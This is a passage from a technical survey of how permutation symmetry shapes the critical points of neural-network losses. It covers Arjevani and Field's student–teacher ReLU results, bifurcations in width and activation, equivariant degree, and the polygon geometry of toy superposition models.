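The same patterns appear in symmetric tensor decomposition, a problem without neurons. A symmetric tensor of order three is a cube of numbers whose entries stay the same under any permutation of their three indices. Decomposing it means writing it as a sum of simple terms, each built from a single vector. The term built from w has, at position (p, q, r), the product of the p-th, q-th and r-th components of w. If the target tensor is the sum of the terms built from the k coordinate vectors, the squared error again has the symmetry group Sₖ × Sₖ. The loss differs only in that a power of the inner product w·v replaces the ReLU formula given earlier.

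*Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (2021) extends the principle to tensor decomposition and describes spurious minima as breaking the symmetry of global minimisers, "but not too much". *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems* (2023) uses tangency arcs to decide whether the critical points in an infinite family are minima, without computing third or higher derivatives. The result suggests that the principle does not depend on the kink in ReLU. Like the ReLU network problem, tensor decomposition matches a sum of k interchangeable terms to a sum of k interchangeable targets.

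*Symmetry & Critical Points* (Arjevani, 2024) gives a more general explanation. It starts from a critical point c with a large isotropy subgroup and considers the critical points of the loss restricted to spheres around c. For generic losses, these points form finitely many curves that start at c, each in the direction of an eigenvector of the Hessian. The argument then has three steps.

1. The symmetry of the loss leaves only certain isotropy subgroups for the curves.
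2. Every critical point close enough to c lies on such a curve.
3. A critical point at the end of a curve keeps at least the symmetry that the curve has.

Without symmetry, a function of n variables generically has 2n such curves, one in each direction along each eigenvector. For k×k matrices on which Sₖ permutes units and inputs together, the possible isotropy subgroups of the curves include Sₖ, Sₖ₋₁, Sₖ₋₂ and Sₖ₋₂ × S₂. They also include groups that combine Sₖ₋₃ with cyclic shifts of the other three units, or Sₖ₋₄ with cyclic shifts of the other four. Arjevani reports that the predicted groups agree with those observed in ReLU networks. Some curves keep all of c's symmetry, so the list is also consistent with the minimum at which all units are reversed.

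The theorem makes large isotropy subgroups much less surprising, but it does not predict the trained weights. It covers all critical points, including saddles, and lists more patterns than training produced. It is also a local result. For large k, the minimum with one reversed unit lies at a distance of about 2 from the nearest permutation matrix. With all units reversed, the distance is about 6 at k = 20 and grows like √(2k). At k = 20, the numerical curves from the global minimum met another critical point or branched after a distance of only 1.0 to 1.5. Connecting the global minimum to the spurious ones may therefore take several curves, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a chain exists.

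### Symmetric losses with asymmetric minima

Arjevani and Field destroyed the pattern by shifting the input distribution. They drew each input uniformly from an interval of length 2 and moved this interval step by step from [−1, 1] to [0, 2]. The inputs remained interchangeable, so the loss kept the symmetry group S₂₀ × S₂₀. But the trained matrices became less and less symmetric, and at [0, 2] they had no symmetry left.

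The reason is easy to see at the end of this range, where every input is positive and the target is x₁ + … + x₂₀. A student with no negative weights is then a linear network, and it has zero loss whenever each column of W adds up to 1. These solutions form a set of 380 dimensions, and almost all of them have no symmetry. Training can stop anywhere on this set, so an exactly symmetric loss is not enough to make the trained network keep part of the symmetry. With Gaussian inputs, by contrast, the only optimal matrices are the relabelled copies of the teacher, so the global minima form a single orbit. Arjevani singles out this property as the condition under which to expect minima that keep part of the symmetry.

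The pattern also weakens with depth. In students with four to six layers, trained on a similar target, Arjevani and Field saw it only in the layers closest to the input. Arjevani later trained three-layer networks on the same sum of ReLUs and found no symmetry in the learned weights, as in the two-cloud task of the first section.

How much the activation function matters also depends on the task. In the student–teacher experiments, ReLU, leaky ReLU and softplus gave the same patterns, but the teacher had already fixed a solution with one unit per input. Class labels do not fix a hidden code in this way. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, Alexander van Meegen and Haim Sompolinsky (2024) studied wide networks whose weights follow a Bayesian posterior and found that the activation function determines how the hidden units represent the classes. Linear units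 use a graded code spread over all units. With sigmoid units, the permutation symmetry breaks and large groups of units share the same code. ReLU units also break the symmetry, but only a few respond strongly to each class. The permutation group is the same in all three cases, so it cannot determine the internal representation on its own.

### Prediction and hindsight

The central observation came before the theory. Safran and Shamir published their matrices in 2018. A year later, Arjevani and Field identified the symmetry in them, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof of why local minima tend to be so symmetric. For the original problem, least symmetry breaking therefore classifies results that were already known.

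The tests with a changed teacher come closer to prediction, because the new symmetry group can be determined from the teacher's weights before any training. The strongest predictions are about which minima exist. By solving small systems of equations, Arjevani and Field found minima that Safran and Shamir's training runs had not detected, and calculated their losses and curvatures for arbitrarily large k. Training avoids these minima, so a configuration can be stable and still be an unlikely result of training. Nobody has derived how often training reaches the remaining families of minima.

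The role of bifurcation theory is also less direct than the patterns suggest. In the second section, partly symmetric configurations appeared when a symmetric state lost stability. Here, all the Hessian's eigenvalues at the identity matrix are positive for every k, so the spurious minima do not branch off from it as k increases, although Arjevani and Field point out that one might expect them to. The minima must come from other critical points, which one can look for by varying k continuously, since the reduced equations also make sense when k is not a whole number.

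## Can a bifurcation explain where non-optimal solutions come from?

The spurious minima of the student–teacher problem do not branch off from the global minimum, so any bifurcation that creates them must happen elsewhere in the landscape. Researchers have looked for one by varying the network's width and the shape of its activation function.

### A network with 5.58 hidden units

Bifurcation theory needs a control parameter that can change by small amounts, and the number of hidden units cannot. The reduced equations for the five entries a to e get around this, because k is only a coefficient in them. For example, each of the first k − 1 rows of the weight matrix has squared length

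a² + (k − 2)b² + c²,

and any two of these rows have the inner product 2ab + (k − 3)b² + c². One can therefore set k = 5.58 and solve for a critical point, even though no such network exists.

Arjevani and Field follow the critical point with one reversed unit in this way. It is a saddle for small k and becomes a minimum at k ≈ 5.58. In actual networks k is an integer, so the point is a saddle at k = 5 and a minimum at k = 6. This agrees with the range from 6 to 20 in which Safran and Shamir had found spurious minima.

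The Hessian can also be followed through fractional k, because its blocks keep the same form. At this critical point, k − 1 units are interchangeable, and the Hessian has at most twelve different eigenvalues for any k. Five belong to weight changes that keep the symmetry, five to copies of the standard group representation (changes that make interchangeable units differ), and two to larger blocks. Arjevani and Field trace the change of stability to one of the standard copies, whose eigenvalue has multiplicity k − 2. If all the other eigenvalues are positive, the saddle at k = 5 therefore has three descending directions.

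The classification of branches for Sₙ then indicates what surrounds the critical point. At k = 6, five units are interchangeable. If k = 6 is close enough to the bifurcation, fifteen saddles should surround the new minimum, five with one descending direction and ten with two. As k falls towards 5.58, the saddles move closer to the minimum and all reach it at the same time. Arjevani and Field describe the creation of the minimum as a simultaneous collision of saddles, whose number grows like 2ᵏ. The new minimum has a very small and shallow basin at first, because the barrier around it grows only as the cube of the distance from the bifurcation. The growth of this basin with k may partly explain why training ends in spurious minima more often as k increases.

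This is the reverse of the pitchfork in the two-weight network, where a symmetric point lost its stability to less symmetric ones. Here the critical point exists on both sides of k ≈ 5.58, keeps the symmetry Sₖ₋₁ throughout, and gains stability. Arjevani and Field therefore conclude that spontaneous symmetry breaking does not produce the spurious minima. This is surprising because the minima look like damaged copies of the global minimum, and "symmetry breaking" suggests that one turned into the other. The phrase correctly describes how the spurious minima compare with the global minimum, but it doesn't explain how they arise.

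Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Arjevani and Field have proved the theorem about saddles for generic losses with this symmetry. The value 5.58 comes from computing where an eigenvalue of this loss changes sign. The conclusion that saddles collide there relies on both results, and also requires the quadratic coefficient of this loss to be nonzero at the crossing. For the hidden minima that training never reaches, Arjevani and Field suggest only that a different block, the exterior square of the standard representation, may be responsible. That block has no quadratic terms, so the theorem does not cover it, although they say the mechanism appears similar.

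### The same event without exact symmetry

A real data set is never exactly symmetric, so Arjevani and Field ask what remains of the collision after a small forced symmetry breaking. Three interchangeable units are enough to see the answer. Add a small constant ε > 0 to the reduced equation for three units, which treats the first unit differently from the other two:

ż = λz + z̄² + ε.

Without ε, the symmetric state is stable for λ < 0. Writing z = x + iy and setting both parts of the equation to zero gives two kinds of solution:

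- y = 0 and x = (−λ ± √(λ² − 4ε))/2, which exist only if λ² ≥ 4ε
- x = λ/2 and y = ±√(3λ²/4 + ε), which exist for every λ

Let ε = 0.01. For λ below −0.2, there are three saddles and one minimum. At λ = −0.2, the minimum merges with one of the saddles and both disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation. Only the other two saddles remain until λ = 0.2, where a new saddle and a maximum appear together. The single bifurcation at λ = 0, where all the critical points met, has become two saddle-node bifurcations and two curves of saddles that continue through the whole range of λ.

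Arjevani and Field call the simplest possible outcome of this kind a minimal model. They prove that for an odd number n of interchangeable units, the minimal model has C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) crossing curves, where C(n, p) is the number of ways to choose p objects from n. The number of saddle-node bifurcations is 2ⁿ⁻¹ minus the number of crossing curves. For n = 17, there are 12,870 crossing curves and 52,666 saddle-node bifurcations.

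The numbers follow from counting the descending directions at each critical point. Two critical points can merge in a saddle-node bifurcation only if their numbers of descending directions differ by one, and a curve of critical points that crosses λ = 0 keeps the same number throughout. For n = 17 and λ < 0, there is one minimum and C(17, p) saddles with p descending directions for each p from 1 to 8. For λ > 0, every critical point has at least eight descending directions. So only points with exactly eight can cross λ = 0, and all the others must disappear in pairs.

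The minimum pairs with one of the 17 saddles that have one descending direction, and both disappear. The remaining 16 pair with 16 of the 136 saddles that have two, which leaves 120. Those pair with 120 of the 680 saddles that have three, and so on. After 26,333 pairs have disappeared, 12,870 of the 24,310 saddles with eight descending directions remain, and these cross to the other side of the bifurcation. By the same argument, 26,333 pairs appear on that side.

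Only one of these 52,666 events involves a minimum. Someone who watched only where training ends would see one spurious minimum appear next to one saddle and would miss the other events. The count measures how complicated the landscape becomes around the event. It is a lower bound, because perturbations that aren't minimal produce more saddle-node bifurcations.

### Extra hidden units turn minima back into saddles

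Increasing k both makes the task harder and widens the network. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) separates these two effects by keeping k inputs and k teacher units but giving the student k + m hidden units, where m is fixed. Each value of m gives its own family of critical points, which the paper follows as k varies.

The spurious minima with one reversed unit exist for k ≥ 6 when there are no extra units (m = 0), and for k ≥ 8 when there is one. Adding two extra units eliminates them for every k without creating new ones. One extra unit is enough to turn the minimum with all units reversed, which keeps the full symmetry Sₖ, into a saddle. In general, minima with less symmetry require more extra units to become saddles.

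In the fully symmetric case, m = 0, the standard representation of Sₖ occurs three times, so symmetry reduces the Hessian on these copies to a 3-by-3 matrix. Adding a unit introduces a fourth copy, so the matrix becomes 4-by-4. To leading order in large k, the eigenvalues are as follows.

| Hidden units | Eigenvalues on the standard group representation, each with multiplicity k − 1 |
|---|---|
| k | 0.091, 0.25, k/4 + 0.25 |
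| k + 1 | −0.0075, 0.091, 0.348, k/4 + 0.5 |

The new eigenvalue is 1/4 − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075, and the other blocks stay positive. The point therefore has k − 1 descending directions, all of which make the k interchangeable units differ. But the formula leaves out terms of order 1/√k, which could outweigh a value this close to zero, so it determines the sign by itself only for large k.

Arjevani and Field also use Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which implies that the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never larger than the smallest eigenvalue of a block along its diagonal. A negative eigenvalue in a small block is therefore enough to prove that a point is a saddle. They use exact algebra to derive the eigenvalues with multiplicity of order k², which make up most of the Hessian's spectrum. For those with multiplicity of order k, which include the ones that change sign here, they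 rely on numerical estimates of the coefficients in the series.

Adding units hardly changes the loss at these critical points, but it creates a direction of descent out of the bad solution. This direction still exists after small changes to the teacher, because a saddle with no zero eigenvalues remains a saddle after a sufficiently small perturbation. At a fixed width, the result therefore does not depend on exact symmetry.

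Extra units also change the global minimum. Two student units that point in the same direction can now together reproduce one teacher unit, for example with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The global minima therefore form a connected set with a singular Hessian instead of a single orbit of isolated points. Arjevani's condition for expecting minima that keep part of the symmetry was that the global minima form such an orbit, so the condition no longer holds. Arjevani and Field report that the non-degenerate spurious minima of wider networks still tend to have large isotropy subgroups.

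### Changing the activation function

*Nonlinear Dynamics In Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* keeps the width fixed in the same student–teacher problem and varies the activation function

σ(z) = max{(1 − α)z, z}.

This function has slope 1 for positive inputs and 1 − α for negative ones. (Many texts instead use α for the slope on negative inputs.) It is linear at α = 0, a leaky ReLU for α between 0 and 1, the ordinary ReLU at α = 1 and the absolute value at α = 2. Other critical points can branch off from the global minimum only at values of α where the Hessian at that minimum becomes singular, so the paper looks for those values. The isotropy subgroup Sₖ splits the Hessian into blocks, and the paper gives these eigenvalues for them.

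| Weight changes | Directions | Eigenvalue | Zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior square, and one copy of the standard group representation | k(k − 1)/2 | α/4 − α/(2π) | 0 |
| Symmetric changes with zero diagonal and zero row sums | k(k − 3)/2 | α/4 + α/(2π) | 0 |
| Two more copies of the standard group representation | 2(k − 1) | two values, each k − 1 times | 0 and α₁(k) |
| Changes that keep the full symmetry Sₖ | 2 | two values | 0 and α₂(k) |

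The two nonzero critical values are

α₁(k) = (2π²k + 8π) / (π²(k − 1) + 4π + 4),

α₂(k) = 2π(2k² − 4k + πk + 4) / ((k − 1)(2πk + π² − 4π − 4)).

The paper concludes that branches leave the global minimum at 0, α₁ and α₂, and that none do for 0 < α < 1, the range used in practice. It also calls the critical values independent of width, which its own formulas contradict. For k = 5, α₁ is 2.21 and α₂ is 3.16, while for k = 100 they are 2.01 and 2.03. Only the critical value 0 is the same for all widths. Both α₁ and α₂ always exceed 2 and approach it as k grows.

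A more serious problem is that the table gives negative Hessian eigenvalues at the global minimum, where none are possible. The loss is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero at that minimum for every α. The eigenvalue α/4 − α/(2π) is negative for every α < 0, and others turn negative beyond α₁.

The error lies in the gradient. Differentiating the paper's own formula for the loss gives α² in one place where its gradient has α, and (α² − 2α + 2)/2 in another where it has ½. Apart from a positive factor, correcting this means replacing α throughout the table by

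β = α²/(α² − 2α + 2).

This quantity is 0 at α = 0, 0.2 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 1 and 2 at α = 2. It stays within [0, 2], so it reaches neither α₁ nor α₂. The only singular case left is the linear network (α = 0), where k(k − 1) eigenvalues are zero, one for each dimension of the flat set of optimal linear networks. These eigenvalues are positive on both sides of α = 0.

The statement about 0 < α < 1 therefore still holds after the correction, in a stronger form. The global minimum is a non-degenerate minimum for every α except 0, so neither varying the activation function nor varying the width makes it a source of spurious minima. Spurious minima can still come from the linear network. Arjevani and Field's continuation from linear networks leads to them, but it starts at other points of the flat set, where one unit is already almost reversed.

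Alexander (2026), in *The Non-Linearity Perturbation Threshold*, also starts from a linear network, and blends in a smooth activation function:

h(z) = (1 − t)z + t·tanh(z), with t running from 0 to 1.

The main example has five inputs and ten hidden units, with fixed outgoing weights between 0.5 and 1.5 and a small penalty on the squared incoming weights. At t = 0, the output depends on only five combinations of the fifty incoming weights. The other 45 directions would be flat without the penalty, which gives each a curvature of 0.004. The smallest eigenvalue falls as t increases and reaches zero at t ≈ 0.72. Only one direction becomes flat there, so Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction leaves one equation in one unknown.

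This works because the outgoing weights all differ, which removes the permutation symmetry of the incoming weights. In a smaller example with two equal outgoing weights and no penalty, the state with two equal units is already degenerate at t = 0 and is a saddle for every t > 0. Symmetry obstructs the standard reduction here, so Alexander removes it by forced symmetry breaking. In the student–teacher problem, by contrast, the critical block keeps its full multiplicity, and symmetry makes the equations solvable.

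Alexander's reduced equation has a quadratic coefficient of −0.0028 and a cubic coefficient of 0.622. The small quadratic term suggests a slightly imperfect pitchfork, and Alexander attributes its size to tanh having no curvature at zero. The positive cubic coefficient would imply that two new minima grow continuously from the old one.

But the formula for the cubic coefficient leaves out the contribution of the eliminated directions, the same kind of term that decided stability in Faye's two-variable example. This contribution is always negative and can be large when other directions are nearly flat. The next eigenvalue is only 0.0006, so a third derivative of 0.011 coupling that direction to the critical one would be enough to reverse the coefficient's sign. In narrower networks, with three to eight units, Alexander's minimiser moves by a visible jump to a new minimum soon after the crossing,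 which is compatible with either sign. The crossing is well supported, but the type of bifurcation is still undetermined.

The crossing in this example also depends on width, occurring for up to 15 hidden units and disappearing for 20 or more. In a wider network, each unit carries a smaller share of the signal and stays in the nearly linear part of tanh, while the penalty keeps its strength. (The paper's methods section gives the penalty as 0.01, but only the value 0.004 from its detailed experiments fits these results.) Extra units therefore stabilise Alexander's critical point, whereas they destabilise Arjevani and Field's spurious minima. The two results don't conflict, because they concern different losses and solutions, but they show that extra width doesn't always remove minima.

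### Counting critical points by their symmetry

A critical point has to be found before it can be followed, but equivariant degree can sometimes establish that critical points with a certain symmetry exist without finding them. The ordinary degree of a loss in a region is a signed count of the critical points there. Each non-degenerate critical point contributes +1 if it has an even number of descending directions and −1 if it has an odd number. The total stays the same when the loss changes continuously, provided that no critical point crosses the boundary of the region. In the two-weight network, the total is 1 both under strong weight decay, which leaves one minimum, and under weak weight decay, which leaves two minima and a saddle (1 + 1 − 1).

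The equivariant version makes this count in each fixed-point subspace, subtracts the contributions of more symmetric points, and divides by the number of copies. The result is a list of integers, one for each type of symmetry. Here is the calculation for the saddle at the origin of the two-weight network.

1. The fixed-point subspace of the sign change contains only the origin, so the count there is 1. This is the coefficient for full symmetry.
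2. In the whole plane the saddle counts −1. Subtracting the 1 already counted leaves −2, and a point without symmetry has two copies, so the coefficient for no symmetry is −1.

For a large disc around the origin, the list must be the same as with strong weight decay, namely 1 for full symmetry and 0 for none. Subtracting the origin's contribution leaves 0 for full symmetry and 1 for none. Because the second number is not zero, the disc must contain other critical points, which are the two minima.

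The same reasoning detects bifurcations. If the list for a small region around a symmetric point changes as a control parameter crosses some value, other critical points must have branched off there. In the leaky-ReLU paper, this gives a coefficient of 2 for the symmetry S₄ at α = 0 when k = 5. The paper infers that at least two orbits with the five-entry pattern branch off from the global minimum. With the corrected Hessian, however, the global minimum is stable on both sides of α = 0, so the list does not change and the inference fails.

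*A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits* (Liu, 2026) extends the method to general architectures. The index consists of the largest symmetry types with non-zero coefficients, together with those coefficients. It requires a compact symmetry group that acts without changing distances, a twice differentiable loss, and a bounded region with no critical points on its boundary. A non-zero coefficient for a subgroup K then guarantees that the region contains at least one critical point whose isotropy subgroup is K or larger.

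A nonzero coefficient guarantees only that a critical point exists. The point may be a saddle or a maximum, and the index does not indicate whether training reaches it. A zero coefficient does not rule out critical points, because their contributions can cancel. They always cancel in a saddle-node bifurcation, where one of the two new points counts +1 and the other −1. In the minimal model, spurious minima appear through this kind of bifurcation once the symmetry is no longer exact, so the index cannot detect their appearance.

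Liu's most informative example is a student–teacher network with four inputs, four units and softplus activation. A small penalty on the fourth power of the weight vector's norm keeps every critical point within distance 10 of the origin. At one critical point, all sixteen weights equal 0.2635. The Hessian there has the four blocks that Sₘ × Sₙ symmetry requires, with these eigenvalues.

| Change in the weights | Directions | Eigenvalue |
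|---|---|---|
| All weights change equally | 1 | 1.147 |
| All units shift weight between inputs in the same way | 3 | 0.949 |
| Some units gain weight and others lose it, equally on all inputs | 3 | −0.045 |
| Units shift weight towards different inputs | 9 | −0.113 |

The matrices with the teacher's symmetry have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so they form a plane. The total count in this plane is 1, and the critical point above contributes −1 because it has one descending direction within the plane. The other critical points in the plane must therefore add up to 2, which is the coefficient for this symmetry in Liu's index. If none of them is degenerate, there are at least two. The same calculation gives 2 for matrices in which three units have the same weights, the fourth differs, and every unit weights all inputs equally. Some of the six types in the index may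 well be saddles, since units that weight all inputs equally have not begun to specialise.

Liu's other two examples mainly demonstrate the technique. The first is a small network that has the rotation and reflection symmetries of three-dimensional space. Its original loss has one continuous orbit of critical points and no others nearby. Liu adds a regulariser that reverses the curvature in five directions. This creates new critical points in a shell around the orbit, which the index correctly detects.

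The last example is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and 45 parameters, whose task is to reproduce its input. The original loss has a large flat family of perfect solutions, and the added terms determine which of them remain critical points in the chosen region. The example shows that the method can handle degenerate critical points, for which simply counting descending directions does not work, but it gives little evidence about which configurations an ordinary transformer would have.

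The transformer calculation also uses only the permutation symmetry of the coordinates inside the head. Liu's theorem does not cover the full query–key symmetry or the positive rescalings of ReLU units, because neither group is compact. With weight decay, the remaining query–key symmetry would be compact, but the calculation would then have to account for continuous families of critical points.

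## Does symmetry predict how features are arranged when they outnumber dimensions?

The student networks of the last two sections had at least one hidden unit for every input. Language models seem to encode far more features of their input than they have hidden dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The polygons from the first section come from a small model of superposition introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022).

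The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m hidden dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that encodes feature i. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

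If only feature j is active, output i equals ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ), which should be zero unless i = j. Two directions at an obtuse angle cause no error here, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. A negative bias also cancels small positive values. Most of the error comes from inputs with several active features, which are rare when features are sparse.

Two features in a single dimension show the trade-off. Suppose each is active with probability 0.1, the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I. A network that encodes them as 1 and −1 makes errors only when both are active, and its loss is about 0.0017(1 + I). A network that encodes only the first, and always outputs the average value of the second, has a loss of about 0.031·I. Encoding both is therefore better once I exceeds 0.057. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks over a wide range of sparsity and importance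 and found the same abrupt change. The two arrangements have equal loss at the boundary, but neither has to appear, vanish or lose stability there, so this change is not in itself a bifurcation.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained networks showed more structure. Elhage and colleagues measured what share of a dimension each feature occupies,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

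and found that the values clustered at a few fractions as sparsity varied.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A large network typically contains many of these shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so they do not interfere with one another. Several of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons settle on a sphere when they repel one another. Elhage and colleagues warned that some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to the toy model.

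### The symmetry of a polygon

When all features are equally important and equally sparse, the loss has two symmetries. One permutes the features, along with their columns of W and their biases. The other applies an orthogonal map O to the hidden space, which leaves the loss unchanged because (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. With two hidden dimensions and c features, the symmetry group is O(2) × S_c.

When five features form a regular pentagon, rotating the plane by 72 degrees moves each feature's direction to its neighbour's place, and relabelling the features then restores the original weights. Neither step alone leaves the weights unchanged. Ten such combinations do, five with a rotation (counting the identity) and five with a reflection. Together they form the pentagon's isotropy subgroup.

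The fixed-point subspace of this subgroup has only two dimensions. All five columns must have the same length l and be 72 degrees apart, with the first on a given axis, and all five biases must equal the same number b. Finding the pentagon therefore means solving two equations in two unknowns instead of fifteen in fifteen, and a regular polygon with more corners also needs only two.

### Which polygons exist

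Chen and colleagues wrote down these equations for the limit of extreme sparsity, in which exactly one feature is active at a time. The loss is then L = H/(3c), where H has a closed form. If all biases are negative but none is below −‖Wᵢ‖², each feature i contributes

Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ)³/(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² − 3(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)bᵢ + 3bᵢ² + bᵢ³/‖Wᵢ‖⁴ + bᵢ³/‖Wᵢ‖².

The sum covers only the other features j whose overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ is larger than −bᵢ. The remaining terms measure how well the network reconstructs feature i.

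| Polygon | Length l | Bias b | H, if there are no other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.237 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.867 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | 1.749 |
| Octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | 2.773 |

The square reconstructs four features perfectly. Chen and colleagues found that the other four polygons are also minima, except that rotating them leaves the loss unchanged. The loss has no well-defined second derivatives at a square, so the usual Hessian test cannot be used to show that the square is a minimum.

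A polygon can also leave features out. An omitted feature adds 1 to H, or 1 − 3/(4c) if its bias equals the feature's average value, 1/(2c). An eighth corner adds 1.024 to H, so with eight identical features, a heptagon that omits one feature has a lower loss than an octagon.

For c from 9 to 203, Chen and colleagues found regular polygons with all c features only when c is a multiple of 4, and they conjecture that no others exist. But their equations assume that an active feature also gives all neighbours within 90 degrees outputs above zero. If the bias keeps the outputs of all but the nearest neighbours at zero, the two equations do have a solution for nine features, with l ≈ 1.617 and b ≈ −1.542. This nonagon is a counterexample to the conjecture, though it matters little for training because it has a higher loss than an octagon that omits one feature. A search therefore has to check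 every pattern of active outputs that the symmetry allows.

Identical features split into encoded and omitted ones in large networks too. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained networks with 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had columns of similar, substantial length and the rest had columns close to zero. The encoded fraction grew continuously with width until it reached 1 at a critical width, which grows like E log(n/E) for n features, where E is the average number active. The lengths take two values, as in the branches for n interchangeable units. In Guo and colleagues' approximation, however, the two lengths remain different at the transition while the omitted group shrinks to zero members. The lengths would merge if a branch were meeting a symmetric state.

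### Which ones training reaches

For six features in two dimensions, Chen and colleagues list eighteen families of critical points. One is the hexagon. Two are pentagons that omit one feature, whose bias is negative in one family and 1/12 in the other. The other fifteen are variants of the square, with up to two positive biases among the omitted features and up to four "dead" corners, whose biases are so negative that their outputs are always zero.

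The hexagon has the lowest loss of these, 0.048. The pentagon with the positive bias has a loss of 0.062 and is a spurious minimum. Symmetry explains why the pentagon's sixth column is zero, since the origin is the only point in the plane that stays fixed when the pentagon rotates.

Chen and colleagues do not report how often training visits each family, but their examples give some idea. In one experiment they used 30 random seeds and started near a square, with a little noise. The appendix shows seven runs that moved from one critical point to another. Three ended at a pentagon, two at a full square, two at squares with dead corners, and none at the hexagon. The starting point favours squares, so these counts are weak evidence about training from ordinary random weights.

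In another experiment, 400 runs started from samples of the Bayesian posterior for 100 examples. Their losses levelled off at values that match the listed families. Some runs moved from the pentagon to its version with a positive bias, but Chen and colleagues never saw one move from a pentagon to a hexagon, the best configuration on the list.

### Sample size and the local learning coefficient

The posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon. Chen and colleagues explain when this happens using the local learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly a critical point constrains the weights. Near a minimum, the volume of parameter space with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases, so a small λ means that many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss.

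In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The six-feature network has 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights and 6 biases. At the hexagon, only rotation leaves the loss unchanged, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon with a negative sixth bias, the omitted feature's two weights and bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.

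The posterior probability of a region around a critical point is proportional to e^(−F), where the free energy F is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

for n examples. Take two invented states: A has loss 0.30 and λ = 2, while B has loss 0.25 and λ = 4.

| Examples n | F for state A | F for state B | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.2 | 43.4 | A |
| 215 | 75.2 | 75.2 | neither |
| 500 | 162.4 | 149.9 | B |

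B fits the data better but occupies less volume. Its advantage in fit grows in proportion to n, while the disadvantage from its smaller volume grows only in proportion to log n, so the preference switches to B near n = 215.

For the pentagon and the hexagon, the same formula puts the switch at about n = 445. Chen and colleagues add a constant for the prior, which favours small weights, and this moves the prediction to 601. When they sampled the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. The agreement is good, though it depends on that constant, which they estimate only roughly. (The likelihood stated in the paper also contains a factor of ½ that its loss omits. With that factor the prediction would be about 1,300, so the sampler presumably used the loss without it.)

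The switch is not a bifurcation, because the average loss L does not depend on n. The pentagon and the hexagon are minima both before and after it, and only their probabilities change. The posterior can also favor solutions in a different order from the one training follows. Training moves from the ordinary pentagon to the pentagon with the positive bias, but by the same formula the second becomes more probable than the first only near n = 1,600, when the hexagon is far more probable than either.

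### Tight frames and association schemes

Polygons are easy to recognise in a plane, but a network with 500 hidden dimensions needs a different test. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Spectral Superposition*. It uses the frame operator F = WWᵀ, a matrix on the hidden space that stays the same when the features are relabelled. Each feature's share of a dimension can be written as

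Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / (WᵢᵀFWᵢ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Dᵢ ≤ WᵢᵀF⁻¹Wᵢ when F is invertible. These bounds sum to m, the number of dimensions, so the shares can't sum to more than m. If they sum to exactly m, every encoded Wᵢ is an eigenvector of F. Features with different eigenvalues are then perpendicular, and those with the same eigenvalue form a tight frame, meaning that their combined WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity on the subspace they span. All the shapes in the table of fractions are tight frames.

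To identify a particular shape, Ivanov and colleagues use association schemes. An association scheme sorts all pairs of objects into classes so that, for any pair, the number of third objects related to each member in a given way depends only on the pair's class. In a pentagon, the classes are "identical", "neighbours" and "not neighbours", and the inner product of two columns depends only on their class. A cluster of features matches a scheme if the matrix of its inner products has the same eigenspaces as the scheme.

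The main assumption is that the shares add up to m. Ivanov and colleagues support it with 3,200 training runs, all using 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. The sums were close to m throughout, though slightly further off when features were very sparse. Ivanov and colleagues did not derive the assumption from the loss, and they only hypothesise that the resulting shapes are stable under gradient descent.

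Even with the assumption, many arrangements remain possible. Two equilateral triangles of equal size form a tight frame at any angle to each other, but they make a regular hexagon only at 60 degrees. Researchers can therefore use the classification to label a shape once training is done, but not to predict which shape will appear.

Other recent theory has a similar gap. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study features that are either on or off. They prove that if all columns have length 1 and form a tight frame with overlaps of equal size, a suitable bias recovers any set of active features whose size is at most of order √m. The proof explains why such arrangements work without explaining why training would produce them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same conclusion about geometric bounds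 in general. It adds that a quadratic objective favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms several small polytopes.

### Deriving a pentagon from a bifurcation

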